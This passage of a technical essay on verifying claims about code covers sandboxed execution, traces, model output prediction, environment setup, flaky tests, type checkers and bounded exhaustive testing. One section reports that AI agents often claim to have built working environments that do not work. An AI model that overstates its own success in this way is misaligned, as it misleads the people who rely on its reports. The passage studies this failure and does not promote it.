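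A single model call given both texts scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language. Back-translation scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher. Some of this gain came from its instructions, which include a list of harmless rewrites and typical mistakes. When the single call got the same list, back-translation still led by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Giving the first model the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the judge then missed more of the defective specifications, as one would expect if the requirement had influenced the description.

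The result is less impressive for anyone who mainly fears false confirmations. Most of the gain came from accepting more faithful specifications, and in Lean the two-step method let through 12% of defective ones, compared with 4% for the single call that had the list. The advantage also shrinks as the judge improves. Amster and colleagues tested this with a variant in which the judge also sees the specification. With the weakest judge, it gained up to 27 points over a plain single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a plain single call, and adding the list brought it within a point of the two-step method in every language. So a strong model with good instructions may not need the second step, and the poor results of GPT-4.1-mini as a judge may not hold for newer models. However, no experiment here tests the newer models on comparing a sentence with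 real code, which is a different task from comparing it with a short specification.

The Dafny pairs also show why a proof can't replace this comparison. In 182 of them, the requirement and the specification disagree, yet the Dafny verifier proves every time that the code meets the specification.

### How translation errors affect the verdict

A perfect checking tool gives the right verdict whenever the translation is faithful. When the translation is unfaithful, the verdict may still be right by luck, but the check gives no reason to believe it. The share of verdicts one can rely on therefore can't exceed the share of faithful translations, however rigorous the proofs.

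That share can be fairly low. Amster and colleagues cite a manual review of a benchmark for verified programs, which found that about a tenth of the specifications were too weak and a further sixth were poorly translated from the task. If the code met every specification in the benchmark, about 27% of the confirmations would be against a flawed specification, even though every proof was correct.

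Screening the specifications first would help a lot. On the Dafny pairs, back-translation rejected 94.5% of the defective specifications and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones. At those rates, about 2% of the accepted specifications would be flawed, according to the base-rate formula. But those were short textbook specifications with planted errors, and natural errors may be harder to spot. Amster and colleagues also cite a study in which a model judge missed a quarter of the specification failures that an executable test had caught. With that miss rate, about 9% of the accepted specifications would be flawed.

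A wrong refutation is easier to notice than a wrong confirmation, because a refutation comes with a counterexample. Anyone who reads that `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` ends with `[5]` can see how the check interpreted "pieces of the given size" and can object. To audit a confirmation, somebody has to read the specification or a back-translation of it. This is less necessary when the claim names the input and the expected output, because that leaves little to interpret. For a claim about all inputs, the translator has to decide the range of inputs, the special cases and how to treat termination.

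## The output on a stated input

A machine can check the claim that `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]` almost as written, by making the call and comparing the result with the stated output. Most of the effort and most of the errors come from the environment in which the call runs.

### Making the call

The check has five steps:

1. Build the environment, which means installing the right Python version and every library that the code needs.
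2. Isolate the process, so that the code can't damage the machine or reach the network.
3. Run the call with limits on time and memory.
4. Capture the result and any error message.
5. Compare the result with the one in the claim.

For the second step, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the most common arrangement. The system starts a fresh container from a known image, runs the code in it and then destroys the container. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and network, and an image is a stored copy of a file system with the software already installed. A fresh container also protects the check, because a file left over from one run could change the result of the next.

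With `chunk` saved in a file named `listtools.py`, this program carries out steps 3 to 5 inside a Linux container:

```python
import ast, resource, subprocess

CALL = "from listtools import chunk; print(repr(chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)))"

def limit_memory():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_AS, (2**29, 2**29))

def check():
    try:
        run = subprocess.run(["python3", "-c", CALL], capture_output=True,
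                             text=True, timeout=5, preexec_fn=limit_memory)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        return "undecided"
    if run.returncode != 0:
        return "read the error message: " + run.stderr
    if ast.literal_eval(run.stdout) == [[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]:
        return "confirmed"
    return "refuted"
```

It starts a second Python process with 512 megabytes of memory and five seconds to run. That process calls `chunk` and prints the result as text. The first process turns the text back into a list, compares it with the expected list, and returns "confirmed" because the two are equal.

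If the process ends with an error, a person or a program has to read the message. A `ValueError` from inside `chunk` refutes the claim. A message that Python can't find `listtools` means step 1 went wrong, so the claim remains undecided.

Even the comparison can go wrong. In Python, `True == 1` holds, so this check would accept `[[True, 2], [3, 4], [5]]`. If the program passed the result as JSON, a common text format for data, the check would also accept tuples in place of lists, because JSON stores both the same way. And if `chunk` printed a progress message, the message would be mixed with the result and the program would fail to read the result. Writing the result to a separate file avoids this last problem.

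### Time limits

Like a step limit, a time limit of, say, five seconds makes a claim decidable, because the check can stop when the time is up. But most explanations contain no such limit. If five seconds pass without a result, the claim with the limit is false, but the claim without it is undecided because the result might still have come later.

The memory limit works the same way. With 512 megabytes, the endless call `chunk([1], 0)` fails after producing several million empty pieces, probably before the five-second limit.

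How long to wait for a run to finish depends on the code. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, ran small Python functions on automatically varied inputs with a five-second limit. The limit cut off 36 runs of 11 programs, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 11 contained infinite loops. A timeout is therefore good evidence that a run of such a small function never ends, though proving it takes a different kind of check. It is much weaker evidence for larger programs. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, mention a benchmark for machine-learning tasks on which a run can take nine hours.

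### Values and branches along the way

An explanation may also describe what happens during the call, such as which branch the program takes or what value a variable has after the second pass of a loop. These claims belong to the same tier, because one run settles them. The only addition is a trace, a record of each executed line and the values of the variables at that point. Python has a built-in hook, `sys.settrace`, that can produce one. For the call above, the trace of the loop comes down to this:

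| Pass | `i` before | Piece appended | `i` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | `[1, 2]` | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | `[3, 4]` | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | `[5]` | 6 |

Suppose somebody writes that this loop stops "when `i` equals the length of the list". They may well predict the right output, so checking the output would not reveal the mistake. The trace shows that the sentence is false, because `i` is 6 at the end and the list has five items.

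Recording slows the program down and can take up a lot of space, so Maimon and colleagues discarded traces with more than 10,000 events or over a megabyte of data. Recording can also change what the program does. For *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) added code that recorded variables at chosen points in programs, then checked that the altered programs still gave their normal output.

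Because a trace gives exact answers, it can also serve to train a language model. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, had a model write short Python programs, ran them in a sandbox and turned the traces into questions with a fixed procedure:

- Whenever a line changes a variable, the procedure creates a question about the variable's new value and type.
- Whenever the line is an `if`, `while` or `for`, or the program jumps back to an earlier line, it creates a question about which line runs next.

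By these rules the run of `chunk` gives 15 questions, eight about values and seven about the next line. One of them would be "What are the value and type of `i` after `i += size` runs for the second time?", with the answer 4 and `int`. Tang and colleagues sampled up to ten questions for each program and trained the model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, or reward, was

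$$R = 2\,\big((1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{output}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{trace}}\big),$$

where $R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the model predicts the program's final output correctly and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{trace}}$ is the share of trace questions it answers correctly, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A model with the right output and eight of ten trace questions right gets 1.8. With the wrong output and the same eight answers, it gets 0.8.

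Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven measures of predicting program behavior from 60.8 to 80.8, slightly above the 77.9 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family without this training. Both the full method and a simpler variant began with training on worked examples from a stronger model. The variant, which was then rewarded only for final answers, reached 76.3, so most of the gain did not come from the trace questions. The trace questions added the remaining 4.5 points, mainly by improving predictions of the next line (from 51.4 to 73.0) and of variables (from 67.2 to 74.5). Improvement on those tests is expected because they closely resemble the training questions. The trace questions added only one or two points on predicting final outputs.

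### Asking a model to predict the output

If a model could predict outputs reliably, there would be no need to run the code. The usual benchmark, CRUXEval, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and by 2026 the best models had nearly solved it. Spiess and colleagues measured 99.1% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they changed the inputs, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6%, and it predicted the output correctly for all ten changed inputs on only 56% of the programs.

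The prompt may explain part of the drop. When the instructions also mentioned types and exceptions, GPT-5.2 scored about 76% on both the original and the changed inputs. So a score of 99% on a public benchmark can depend on the exact wording of the question, which is a weakness in a checking tool.

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on harder programs. They took 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests, and gave the models a short-running and a long-running input for each. The models also had to predict the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and just after it. In one case, the program goes through a loop five times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The models could not run code or use any other tools.

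| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

Longer runs also tend to involve larger numbers and longer outputs, so length alone may not explain the drop. Thirty of the cases use a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. On these, the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly. This is only one routine, but it comes from the kind of code that people need explained.

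Comparing a model's predicted output with the claimed output is much more likely to reject a true claim than to confirm a false one. If the model predicts the right output 77% of the time, the check rejects 23% of true claims. It confirms a false claim only if the model predicts the same wrong output, and there are usually many possible wrong outputs. The exception is a model that checks its own explanation, since it may repeat the misreading that produced the claim.

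A correct prediction can also rest on bad reasoning. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, read the reasoning of six models by hand and found that it was flawed in up to 61% of the cases where the output was right. The models were small (at most 8 billion parameters) and are now old, so the figure shouldn't apply to current ones. Running the code avoids this problem because the trace records what the program did.

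Prediction is still useful when running code is impractical. Maimon and colleagues cite missing dependencies, incomplete code and the work of setting up sandboxes, among other reasons. They had a model turn execution traces into plain-language explanations, kept only those that ended in the true output, and trained other models on them. After further training with rewards for correct predictions, a version of Meta's Code World Model correctly predicted the output of its own contest solutions 80 to 87% of the time, compared with 58 to 69% for the official version. Such a model can write several solutions, simulate each on the example tests and submit the one that seems to pass the most. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points. A fallible check is good enough for choosing between candidates, but it makes more sense to judge a single claim by running the code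 whenever possible.

### What a run costs

The call to `chunk` takes about a microsecond of processor time. Starting Python takes far longer, and *Sandlock* (2026) treats 50 milliseconds as typical for a short Python run. The sandbox also takes time to start. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, one commercial service boots a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, in under 200 milliseconds.

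Libraries make this slower. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how long a sandbox takes to get ready to run code that uses common libraries for data analysis and machine learning. With nothing stored on the machine, preparing a sandbox with three such libraries took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that contained them. With the libraries already on disk in precompiled form, importing one took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a process's memory from just after the import, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

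Restoring a snapshot also takes time, which Sivaraman and colleagues measured at 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. A snapshot with every popular package would be slow to load, and one with few packages would leave the rest to import from disk. Their system therefore keeps a set of small snapshots and picks the one with the lowest expected total time for each piece of code.

This assumes somebody knows which packages the code needs. For an unfamiliar repository (a project's collection of source files), finding out can take longer than everything else together. The repository may need a particular compiler, an old version of a library and a database, and its instructions may be wrong. Language-model agents now do much of this work by reading the files, writing an installation script, running it and fixing what fails.

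In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), such an agent produced working environments for 20 to 30% of repositories, taking about 30 seconds per attempt. In *Speculative Forking*, Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report on 334 tasks from 40 repositories in nine programming languages, counting an environment as working if the tests for a known bug failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Their system, SpecBuild, tries several installation routes in parallel and returns the first environment its agent considers finished.

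| System and model | Working environments | Average time | Average model cost | Model cost per working environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBuild, GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | 20.8 min | $3.12 | $5.34 |
| MEnvAgent (best earlier system), GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 26.8 min | $0.98 | $2.11 |
| SpecBuild, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.8% | 28.0 min | $0.05 | $0.16 |

The last column shows the average cost divided by the success rate. The cheap model has a low cost by that measure, but it leaves more than two thirds of the tasks without a working environment, so all claims about those tasks that require running the code remain undecided.

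Python projects seem to be easier. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own system succeeded on 92 of 100 Python repositories and Claude Code on 73, both using the same underlying model. But language models judged success, with one looking for faults in the installation and another testing each alleged fault. The repositories also had to contain tests, which probably excludes some of the messiest ones.

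Both studies show that an agent's own report of success is unreliable. With GPT-5.5, SpecBuild submitted an environment for 75% of the tasks, and about 22% of those submissions didn't work. Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap for the tool from *EnvBench* (2025), a collection of repositories for testing automatic setup. The tool's environments passed a check that looks for missing imports without running anything in 90% of the repositories, but only 38% passed when the checking model tried to import the packages.

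A broken environment is more dangerous than a missing one because it can produce wrong verdicts. If a library fails to load, the function raises an error, and a poorly designed check will count that error as refuting the explanation. One safeguard is to run a few calls with known results first and give no verdicts until they pass.

Once built, an environment can be used to check many claims. If the model cost is $3.12 for a repository and there are a thousand claims about its code, that is about a third of a cent per claim. For a single claim about one function, twenty minutes of setup takes more than a billion times as long as the function call.

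### When the same call gives different results

So far, one run has been enough because `chunk` always does the same thing with the same arguments. Many functions don't, usually because they also depend on something in the environment that the claim leaves out.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | a function shuffles a list | fix the seed, the number from which the generator computes all others |
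| Clock | a report has today's date in its title | replace the clock with a fixed time |
| Set ordering | `list({"a", "b", "c"})` can have a different order in each Python process | compare the items as sets, or fix Python's hash seed |
| Threads | two threads append to the same list | repeat the run |
| Network | a function fetches an exchange rate | replay a recorded reply |
| Library versions | `5 / 2` is 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3 | store the exact versions with the claim |
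| Floating-point numbers | `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false | accept a small difference |

Most of these remedies narrow the claim. A fixed seed confirms the result only for that seed, and a recorded reply confirms what the function does only when the server gives that reply. A tolerance instead accepts results that differ from the claim. Maimon and colleagues allowed differences of 0.00001 between decimal numbers, which is sensible for results around 1. But if the result should be 0.000001, that absolute tolerance would accept a number ten times as large.

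Another option is to avoid such code. For a test with real libraries, Tang and colleagues removed every task whose description or solution contained keywords for random numbers, files or databases, which left 241 tasks. This works for a benchmark, where one can choose the programs, but an explanation of a backup script has to cover its file operations.

If results vary, the sentence "it returns `y`" has two readings. One matching run confirms that the function can return `y`. For the reading that it always returns `y`, one mismatch is a refutation, and any number of matches leaves the claim undecided. (That a function always gives the same result for the same input is a claim in its own right, about side effects and hidden inputs.)

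### How many runs are enough

Suppose a function returns a wrong result with probability $p$ each time it runs, perhaps because two threads sometimes get in each other's way. A single run misses the error with probability $1-p$. If the runs are independent, the probabilities multiply, so $k$ runs all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.02$, the probability that fifty runs all miss the error is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36, so they detect it about 64% of the time. Detecting it at least 95% of the time takes $k$ runs with $0.98^k \le 0.05$. This gives $k \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.98 \approx 148.3$, or 149 runs. For small $p$, the number needed for 95% is roughly $3/p$.

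The formula can also show which error rates are unlikely after a series of error-free runs. After fifty such runs, an error rate of 6% or more is unlikely, because it would have produced at least one error over 95% of the time. An error rate of 1% would produce no errors in about 60% of fifty-run series.

Finding rare errors can take a lot of processor time. A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes a search for flaky tests in 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers. The researchers ran the tests 10,000 times for each release, which took about 70 years of processor time in total. By the formula, 10,000 runs have only a 63% chance of catching a failure that has a 1 in 10,000 probability on each run, and a 95% chance would take almost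 30,000 runs.

Measured rates of flakiness therefore depend on which programs were tested and how thoroughly someone looked. Chen and colleagues had to discard two of 320 contest programs, or 0.6%, because their output varied. Contest programs read some text and print an answer, so they avoid most of the causes in the table. The rate is probably higher in software with threads and network connections. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) uses records of automated builds that developers had already rerun, which takes less work. A rate calculated from such records covers only the builds that developers chose to rerun.

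In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tend to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per cluster. They attribute this to shared causes, such as a connection that all the tests in a cluster depend on. So if a dozen claims about a program fail in the same run, it is worth repeating the run before concluding that the explanation contains a dozen errors. They also cite an industrial case study in which developers spent 1.28% of their working time repairing flaky tests.

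Shared causes also limit the rerun formula, because it assumes independent runs. If an error appears only under certain set orderings and the check uses the same hash seed every time, all 149 runs use the same ordering and establish no more than one run would. The runs have to vary whatever might cause the error, which means using new seeds and perhaps a different number of processors.

A single wrong return value refutes a claim about what a function always returns, even if later runs pass. The common practice of rerunning a flaky test and accepting it if a later attempt passes is therefore a mistake for such claims. A function that is wrong half the time will pass at least one of three attempts with probability $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5%, so this practice would usually confirm a false claim. A rerun is justified when the failure came from the environment, such as a network outage.

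## Types and signatures

A type checker works out from the code, without running it, what kind of value each expression produces. In about a second, it can confirm that whatever `chunk` returns is a list of lists of integers, which no number of runs could confirm.

Three claims sound almost alike here:

- The signature of `chunk` gives the return type as `list[list[int]]`.
- The body of `chunk` type-checks against that signature.
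- Every value that `chunk` returns is a list of lists of integers.

The claim about the signature concerns only the program's text, and reading one line settles it. The claim that the body type-checks concerns what a tool reports. Only the claim about returned values is about what the code does, and it is usually what people mean when they write "it returns a list of lists".

Python doesn't enforce annotations when a program runs, so a function's signature can differ from what the function does. Nacu and Lucanu (2025), in *Navigating the Python Type Jungle*, give the example of a function `add` that returns `x + y`, although its annotations declare two dictionaries as input and a list as output. Python can't add dictionaries, but `add(1, 2)` runs and returns 3, contrary to the signature. A type checker would reject the function.

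### Deriving the type of `chunk`

These are the steps in mypy, for years the reference implementation of Python's type rules:

| Code | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `items`, `size` | parameters have the types in the signature | `list[int]` and `int` |
| `i = 0` | a whole number is an `int` | `i` is an `int` |
| `len(items) > i` | `len` gives an `int`, and Python can compare two of them | accepted |
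| `items[i:i+size]` | `int` plus `int` is `int`, and a slice of a list has the same type as the list | `list[int]` |
| `out = []`, then `out.append(...)` | the first item appended to an empty list sets its element type | `out` is a `list[list[int]]` |
| `i += size` | `int` plus `int` is `int` | `i` is still an `int` |
| `return out` | the type must fit the declared return type | accepted |

The derivation covers loops of any length because, by the rule for `i += size`, if `i` is an integer before a pass, it is an integer afterwards. The checker also doesn't have to determine whether the loop ends, since the claim covers only calls that return. A Python signature doesn't cover exceptions or side effects. Java methods must declare some exceptions, and a few languages track side effects with effect types.

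The checker also compares every call with the signature. For `chunk([1, 2, 3], 2.0)`, mypy reports that the second argument is a `float` but the signature declares an `int`. The call would fail, because Python doesn't accept 2.0 as a position in a slice. But mypy also rejects `chunk([], 2.0)`, which returns an empty list without reaching the slice.

Mypy accepts `chunk([1, 2, 3], True)` because `bool` is a subtype of `int` in Python. `True` behaves like 1, so the call returns `[[1], [2], [3]]`. The claim about returned values holds, although the call is probably a mistake.

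### Why it is cheap, and what it gives up

A type checker treats 3, 7 and −40 alike, because each of them is an `int`. One reading of the code therefore covers infinitely many inputs, just as tracking only "even" and "odd" was enough to show that a formula always gives an odd number. The checker also loses information in the same way, and it rejects some correct programs as a result. Here is one:

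```python
def pick(flag: bool) -> int:
    x = 1 if flag else "one"
    if flag:
        return x
    return 0
```

This function always returns an integer, because `x` is 1 whenever the program reaches `return x`. Pyright, Microsoft's type checker for Python, records that `x` is an integer or a string, but not that its type depends on `flag`. It therefore rejects `return x`, as does mypy. An error from a type checker shows that the code doesn't type-check, but whether the function can return the wrong type remains undecided until somebody finds an input that makes it do so.

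Checkers also make mistakes on code that looks harmless. bernat.tech's *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* (2026) describes a nine-line program that runs without errors but that five checkers got wrong, including mypy, Pyright, Meta's Pyrefly and Astral's ty. Its function `choose` returns one of its two arguments at random. The signature requires both arguments to have the same type, but that type can be a union such as "`None` or an integer", so checkers accept `choose(None, 2)`. The program, however, fixes the first argument as `None` and supplies the 2 later. A checker that assigns a type as soon as it reaches `None` then rejects the 2. Another strategy accepts the 2 but drops `None` from the possible results. This error is worse for checking explanations, because it confirms a false claim about what the call can return. Astral is changing ty to keep all the constraints until the call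 is complete.

### The worst case

Some languages work out nearly all types without annotations. In ML, a family of languages that includes OCaml, this can take exponential time. Consider these definitions:

```ocaml
let f0 x = (x, x)
let f1 x = f0 (f0 x)
let f2 x = f1 (f1 x)
let f3 x = f2 (f2 x)
```

The result of `f0` contains two copies of `x`, that of `f1` four, that of `f2` sixteen and that of `f3` 256. Each new line squares the number, so `fn` gives $2^{2^n}$ copies, which is over four billion for `f5`, and its type has as many parts. A checker can store each repeated part only once, which reduces the time it needs from doubly exponential to exponential, and proofs from 1990 show that no algorithm can do better in general. This rarely matters in practice, since programmers have to read the types of their functions and seldom write ones with types this large.

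In *Java Generics are Turing Complete*, Grigore (2016) proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can always decide whether one Java type is a subtype of another. Roth (2022) extended the result to Python in *Python Type Hints are Turing Complete*.

Both proofs depend on contravariant types, for which the order of subtypes reverses. Suppose `N[T]` is the type of a printer for values of type `T`. A printer for arbitrary objects can print integers, so `N[object]` is a subtype of `N[int]`, although `int` is a subtype of `object`.

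Roth gives an example with a class `C[X]` that inherits from `N[N[C[C[X]]]]`. Written without brackets, and with `A` for `Any`, the checker's work looks like this:

1. The program asks whether `C A` is a subtype of `N C A`.
2. Since `C A` inherits from `N N C C A`, the checker asks whether `N N C C A` is a subtype of `N C A`.
3. Both sides start with `N`, so the checker removes it and swaps the sides, which gives the question whether `C A` is a subtype of `N C C A`.
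4. The same replacement and swap lead to the question whether `C C A` is a subtype of `N C C A`.

This is the original question with one more `C` on each side, so the checker never reaches an answer. In Roth's test, mypy crashed with a segmentation fault instead of running forever, probably because it starts each question before finishing the previous one and ran out of space.

Grigore's proof uses the same two moves to run a Turing machine. The sequence of class names holds the machine's tape, and the point where the two sides of the subtype question meet acts as the head. Inheritance rules rewrite the names at that point, and swapping the sides lets the head move the other way. Grigore chooses the classes so that the subtype relation holds exactly when the machine halts. In Grigore's version the head has to cross the tape between any two machine steps, while Roth's version takes at most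 eight subtype steps per machine step.

The construction needs two features. The first, contravariance, is common in ordinary code, and Java's standard method for searching a sorted list relies on it. The second, which ordinary code does not use, is a class whose ancestors mention ever larger versions of the class itself. Roth points out that Scala and .NET forbid such classes. Python allows them, and according to Roth, forbidding them would break backward compatibility and might still not make type checking decidable.

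Restricting the language further helps. Jia Chen, who works on Pyrefly at Meta, wrote a formal description of a small part of Python in the proof assistant Lean. According to bernat.tech, the description includes proofs that type checking always finishes and that a program without `Any` that passes never has a type error when it runs.

### Measured speed

The most detailed timings of Python checkers come from the speed test in Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison*. Its makers have an interest in the outcome, but they published their method and raw data. In April 2026 they ran four checkers on 53 packages on a laptop, starting from scratch each time. Three of the packages are shown here:

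| Checker | flask | pandas | numpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| mypy | 2.0 s | 13.9 s | 8.0 s |
| Pyright | 1.2 s | 144.4 s | 70.9 s |
| Pyrefly | 0.2 s | 1.9 s | 4.8 s |
| ty | 0.2 s | 1.5 s | 30.6 s |

The slow packages have functions with dozens of alternative signatures, types that are unions of many others, and unannotated code, which requires the checker to infer more. Pyrefly's developers suspect that a bug caused ty's result on numpy.

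These rankings can change quickly. In Pyrefly's figures from August 2026, Pyright took 8.8 seconds on pandas, one sixteenth of its April time, and mypy took 18.3. The machine, versions and settings may all have differed, but such a large gap for one tool suggests that the April time is weak evidence of Pyright's general speed.

An independent comparison by Dickey (2026), *How we chose Positron's Python type checker*, found much smaller differences in how quickly checkers respond inside an editor on a small project. Pyrefly took 5.8 seconds to start, Basedpyright (a community version of Pyright) 3.1, and ty 2.2. The first suggestion while typing took 88 to 190 milliseconds. Dickey's company considered all of them fast enough and chose Pyrefly despite its slower start.

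TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, has sped up similarly. According to Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026), the new native compiler builds the VS Code editor in 10.6 seconds, compared with 125.7 seconds for version 6. On five projects, it was 7.7 to 11.9 times as fast as version 6. These are the vendor's figures and cover whole builds, including parsing and writing output files.

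Even the slowest of these checks takes little time per function if it settles the types of thousands of functions at once. The checks don't require running the project, so they avoid much of the setup needed for testing. But the checker still needs type information for the libraries the code uses, and it treats their values as unknown where that information is missing.

### How a passing check can mislead

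Python has gradual typing, which means that programmers can annotate some parts of a program and leave the rest alone. The type `Any` connects the two. A checker accepts an `Any` value wherever the code needs some other type, and the other way round. For example, Python's function for reading JSON has the return type `Any`, so this passes under mypy's default settings:

```python
def parse(text: str) -> list[list[int]]:
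    return json.loads(text)
```

If `text` contains the JSON string `"hello"`, `parse` returns a string. The checker has confirmed nothing about this value, because it assumed the signature was correct.

Jia Chen's formal description shows that, in a language with `Any`, passing the type checker doesn't guarantee that a program will run without type errors, but every such error can be traced to a place where an `Any` value enters typed code. The proof inserts a run-time check at each of these places and shows that a failing check leads back to the annotation that introduced the `Any`. A claim about types therefore deserves more trust when no `Any` feeds into the result.

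Most Python code has few or no type annotations. *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2025) cites a 2022 study of almost ten thousand popular Python repositories, of which only 7% used annotations. Those that did had annotated about 8% of their arguments and return types.

A cast has a similar effect to `Any`. `cast(int, value)` makes the checker treat `value` as an integer but does nothing when the program runs. Checkers also depend on the declared types of library functions being correct. Much of Python's standard library has no annotations, so checkers take its types from typeshed, a separate collection. The derivation for `chunk` used typeshed's types for `len` and slices. If a typeshed entry were wrong, mypy could confirm a false claim even though it had applied its own rules correctly.

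An annotation can also be too general to catch an error. Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger show this with a function that adds two numbers or joins two strings. QuAC, an automatic tool, annotated both parameters as "anything that supports addition". With that annotation, mypy accepts `add(10, "bar")`, which fails when run because Python can't add a number and a string.

Some gaps in type checking are deliberate. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, recalled at the 2026 summit that mypy was originally meant to be "useful, not perfect", which included accepting unsound behavior where the sound rule would make typical code too complicated. For example, mypy lets programmers pass an integer wherever the annotation is `float`. Floats have a `hex` method but integers don't, so a function that calls `x.hex()` on a parameter `x: float` passes mypy's check but fails when given 5.

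Two checkers can also disagree about the same code. After `x = []` and `x.append(1)`, mypy and Pyrefly infer that `x` is a list of integers and report an error at `x.append("two")`. According to Pyrefly's comparison, Pyright treats `x` as a list of `Any` and reports nothing. `chunk` also starts with an empty list. If its loop appended `i` instead of the slice, `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` would return `[0, 2, 4]`, and by this rule Pyright would still accept the function as returning a list of lists. With the annotation `out: list[list[int]] = []`, Pyright would report the error.

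ty is more permissive still. Its developers want correct code to stay free of errors when somebody removes an annotation. Dickey shows both sides of this policy. ty accepts a program that puts a string into a list of numbers, which is legal Python, while Pyrefly, Basedpyright and a fourth checker, Zuban, all reject it. But ty also accepts a program that adds 1 to the result of an unannotated function that returns a string. That program fails when it runs, and the other three report the error.

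An official test suite measures how closely checkers follow Python's written type rules. Each test marks the lines where a checker should report an error, so a checker can fail by reporting an error on a valid line or by missing a marked one. Pyrefly's published results for August 2026 are 96.9% for Pyrefly, 93.4% for Pyright and 74.8% for mypy. The latest available score for ty is 53.2%, from March, in the conformance part of Pyrefly's *Python Type Checker Comparison*. The scores don't measure how often a checker is right about real code, because a rare feature can count as much as a common one and the suite hardly covers how checkers infer types when annotations are missing.

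A stored type-checking result should include the checker's name, version and settings. Even "strict mode" turns on different checks in mypy, Pyright and Pyrefly. Microsoft warns that TypeScript 7's results can, in rare cases, depend on how many checking processes run in parallel.

### Types observed while the program runs

The alternative is to run the program and record the types that occur. This takes care, because Python's built-in test `isinstance` checks whether a value is a list but not what types its elements have. For protocols, which specify the methods a value must have, it checks only that the methods exist. Nacu and Lucanu define a protocol whose method `foo` takes an integer and returns a boolean. Python's run-time check accepts a class whose `foo` takes a string and returns an integer, while mypy reports the mismatch.

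RightTyper (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger) records types while a program runs and turns them into annotations. It records types for the first five calls of each function, then only for calls that fall within short windows, which open at random times about twice a second. It checks every element of containers with up to 32 entries. In larger containers, it takes at least 24 samples and stops once types seen only once make up less than 5% of the sample, or after 128 samples.

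Sampling keeps the slowdown small. RightTyper added about 27% on average to the running time of a set of benchmark programs, while two older tools, PyAnnotate and MonkeyType, made the programs 4 and 25 times as slow. But sampling can miss rare types, and RightTyper found every type in only 85% of its observations of large containers.

Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger removed the annotations from five well-maintained Python packages and had several tools restore them. They compared the results with 10,964 original annotations by measuring how many methods and attributes the two types share. Average similarity was 77.2% for RightTyper, 72.6% for GPT-4o (now an old model) and 57.5% for MonkeyType. Developers often write a broader type than any run needs, such as "any sequence of strings" for a function that only ever receives lists. The measure counts that as a difference, so RightTyper's score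 doesn't mean that 23% of the observed types were wrong.

Observed types, like any other test result, cover only the code that ran. One call to `parse` that returns a string refutes its signature, which mypy had accepted. But if a function returns `None` only in a branch that never runs, RightTyper can't record it. If the signature declares a list as the return type, mypy would normally report that branch without running the code.

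## Every input within a bound

A type checker covers infinitely many inputs, but it only checks what kind of value the code returns. One can check the value itself by limiting the inputs and the number of steps, which leaves finitely many cases. For `chunk`, such a claim might be that joining the pieces gives back `items` for every list of at most four items, each 0 or 1, and every `size` from 1 to 4.

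### Trying every input

There is one empty list, and there are two lists with one item, four with two, eight with three and sixteen with four, or 31 in all. With four sizes for each list, that makes 124 calls:

```python
from itertools import product

for n in range(5):
    for values in product([0, 1], repeat=n):
        for size in range(1, 5):
            items = list(values)
            assert sum(chunk(items, size), []) == items
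```

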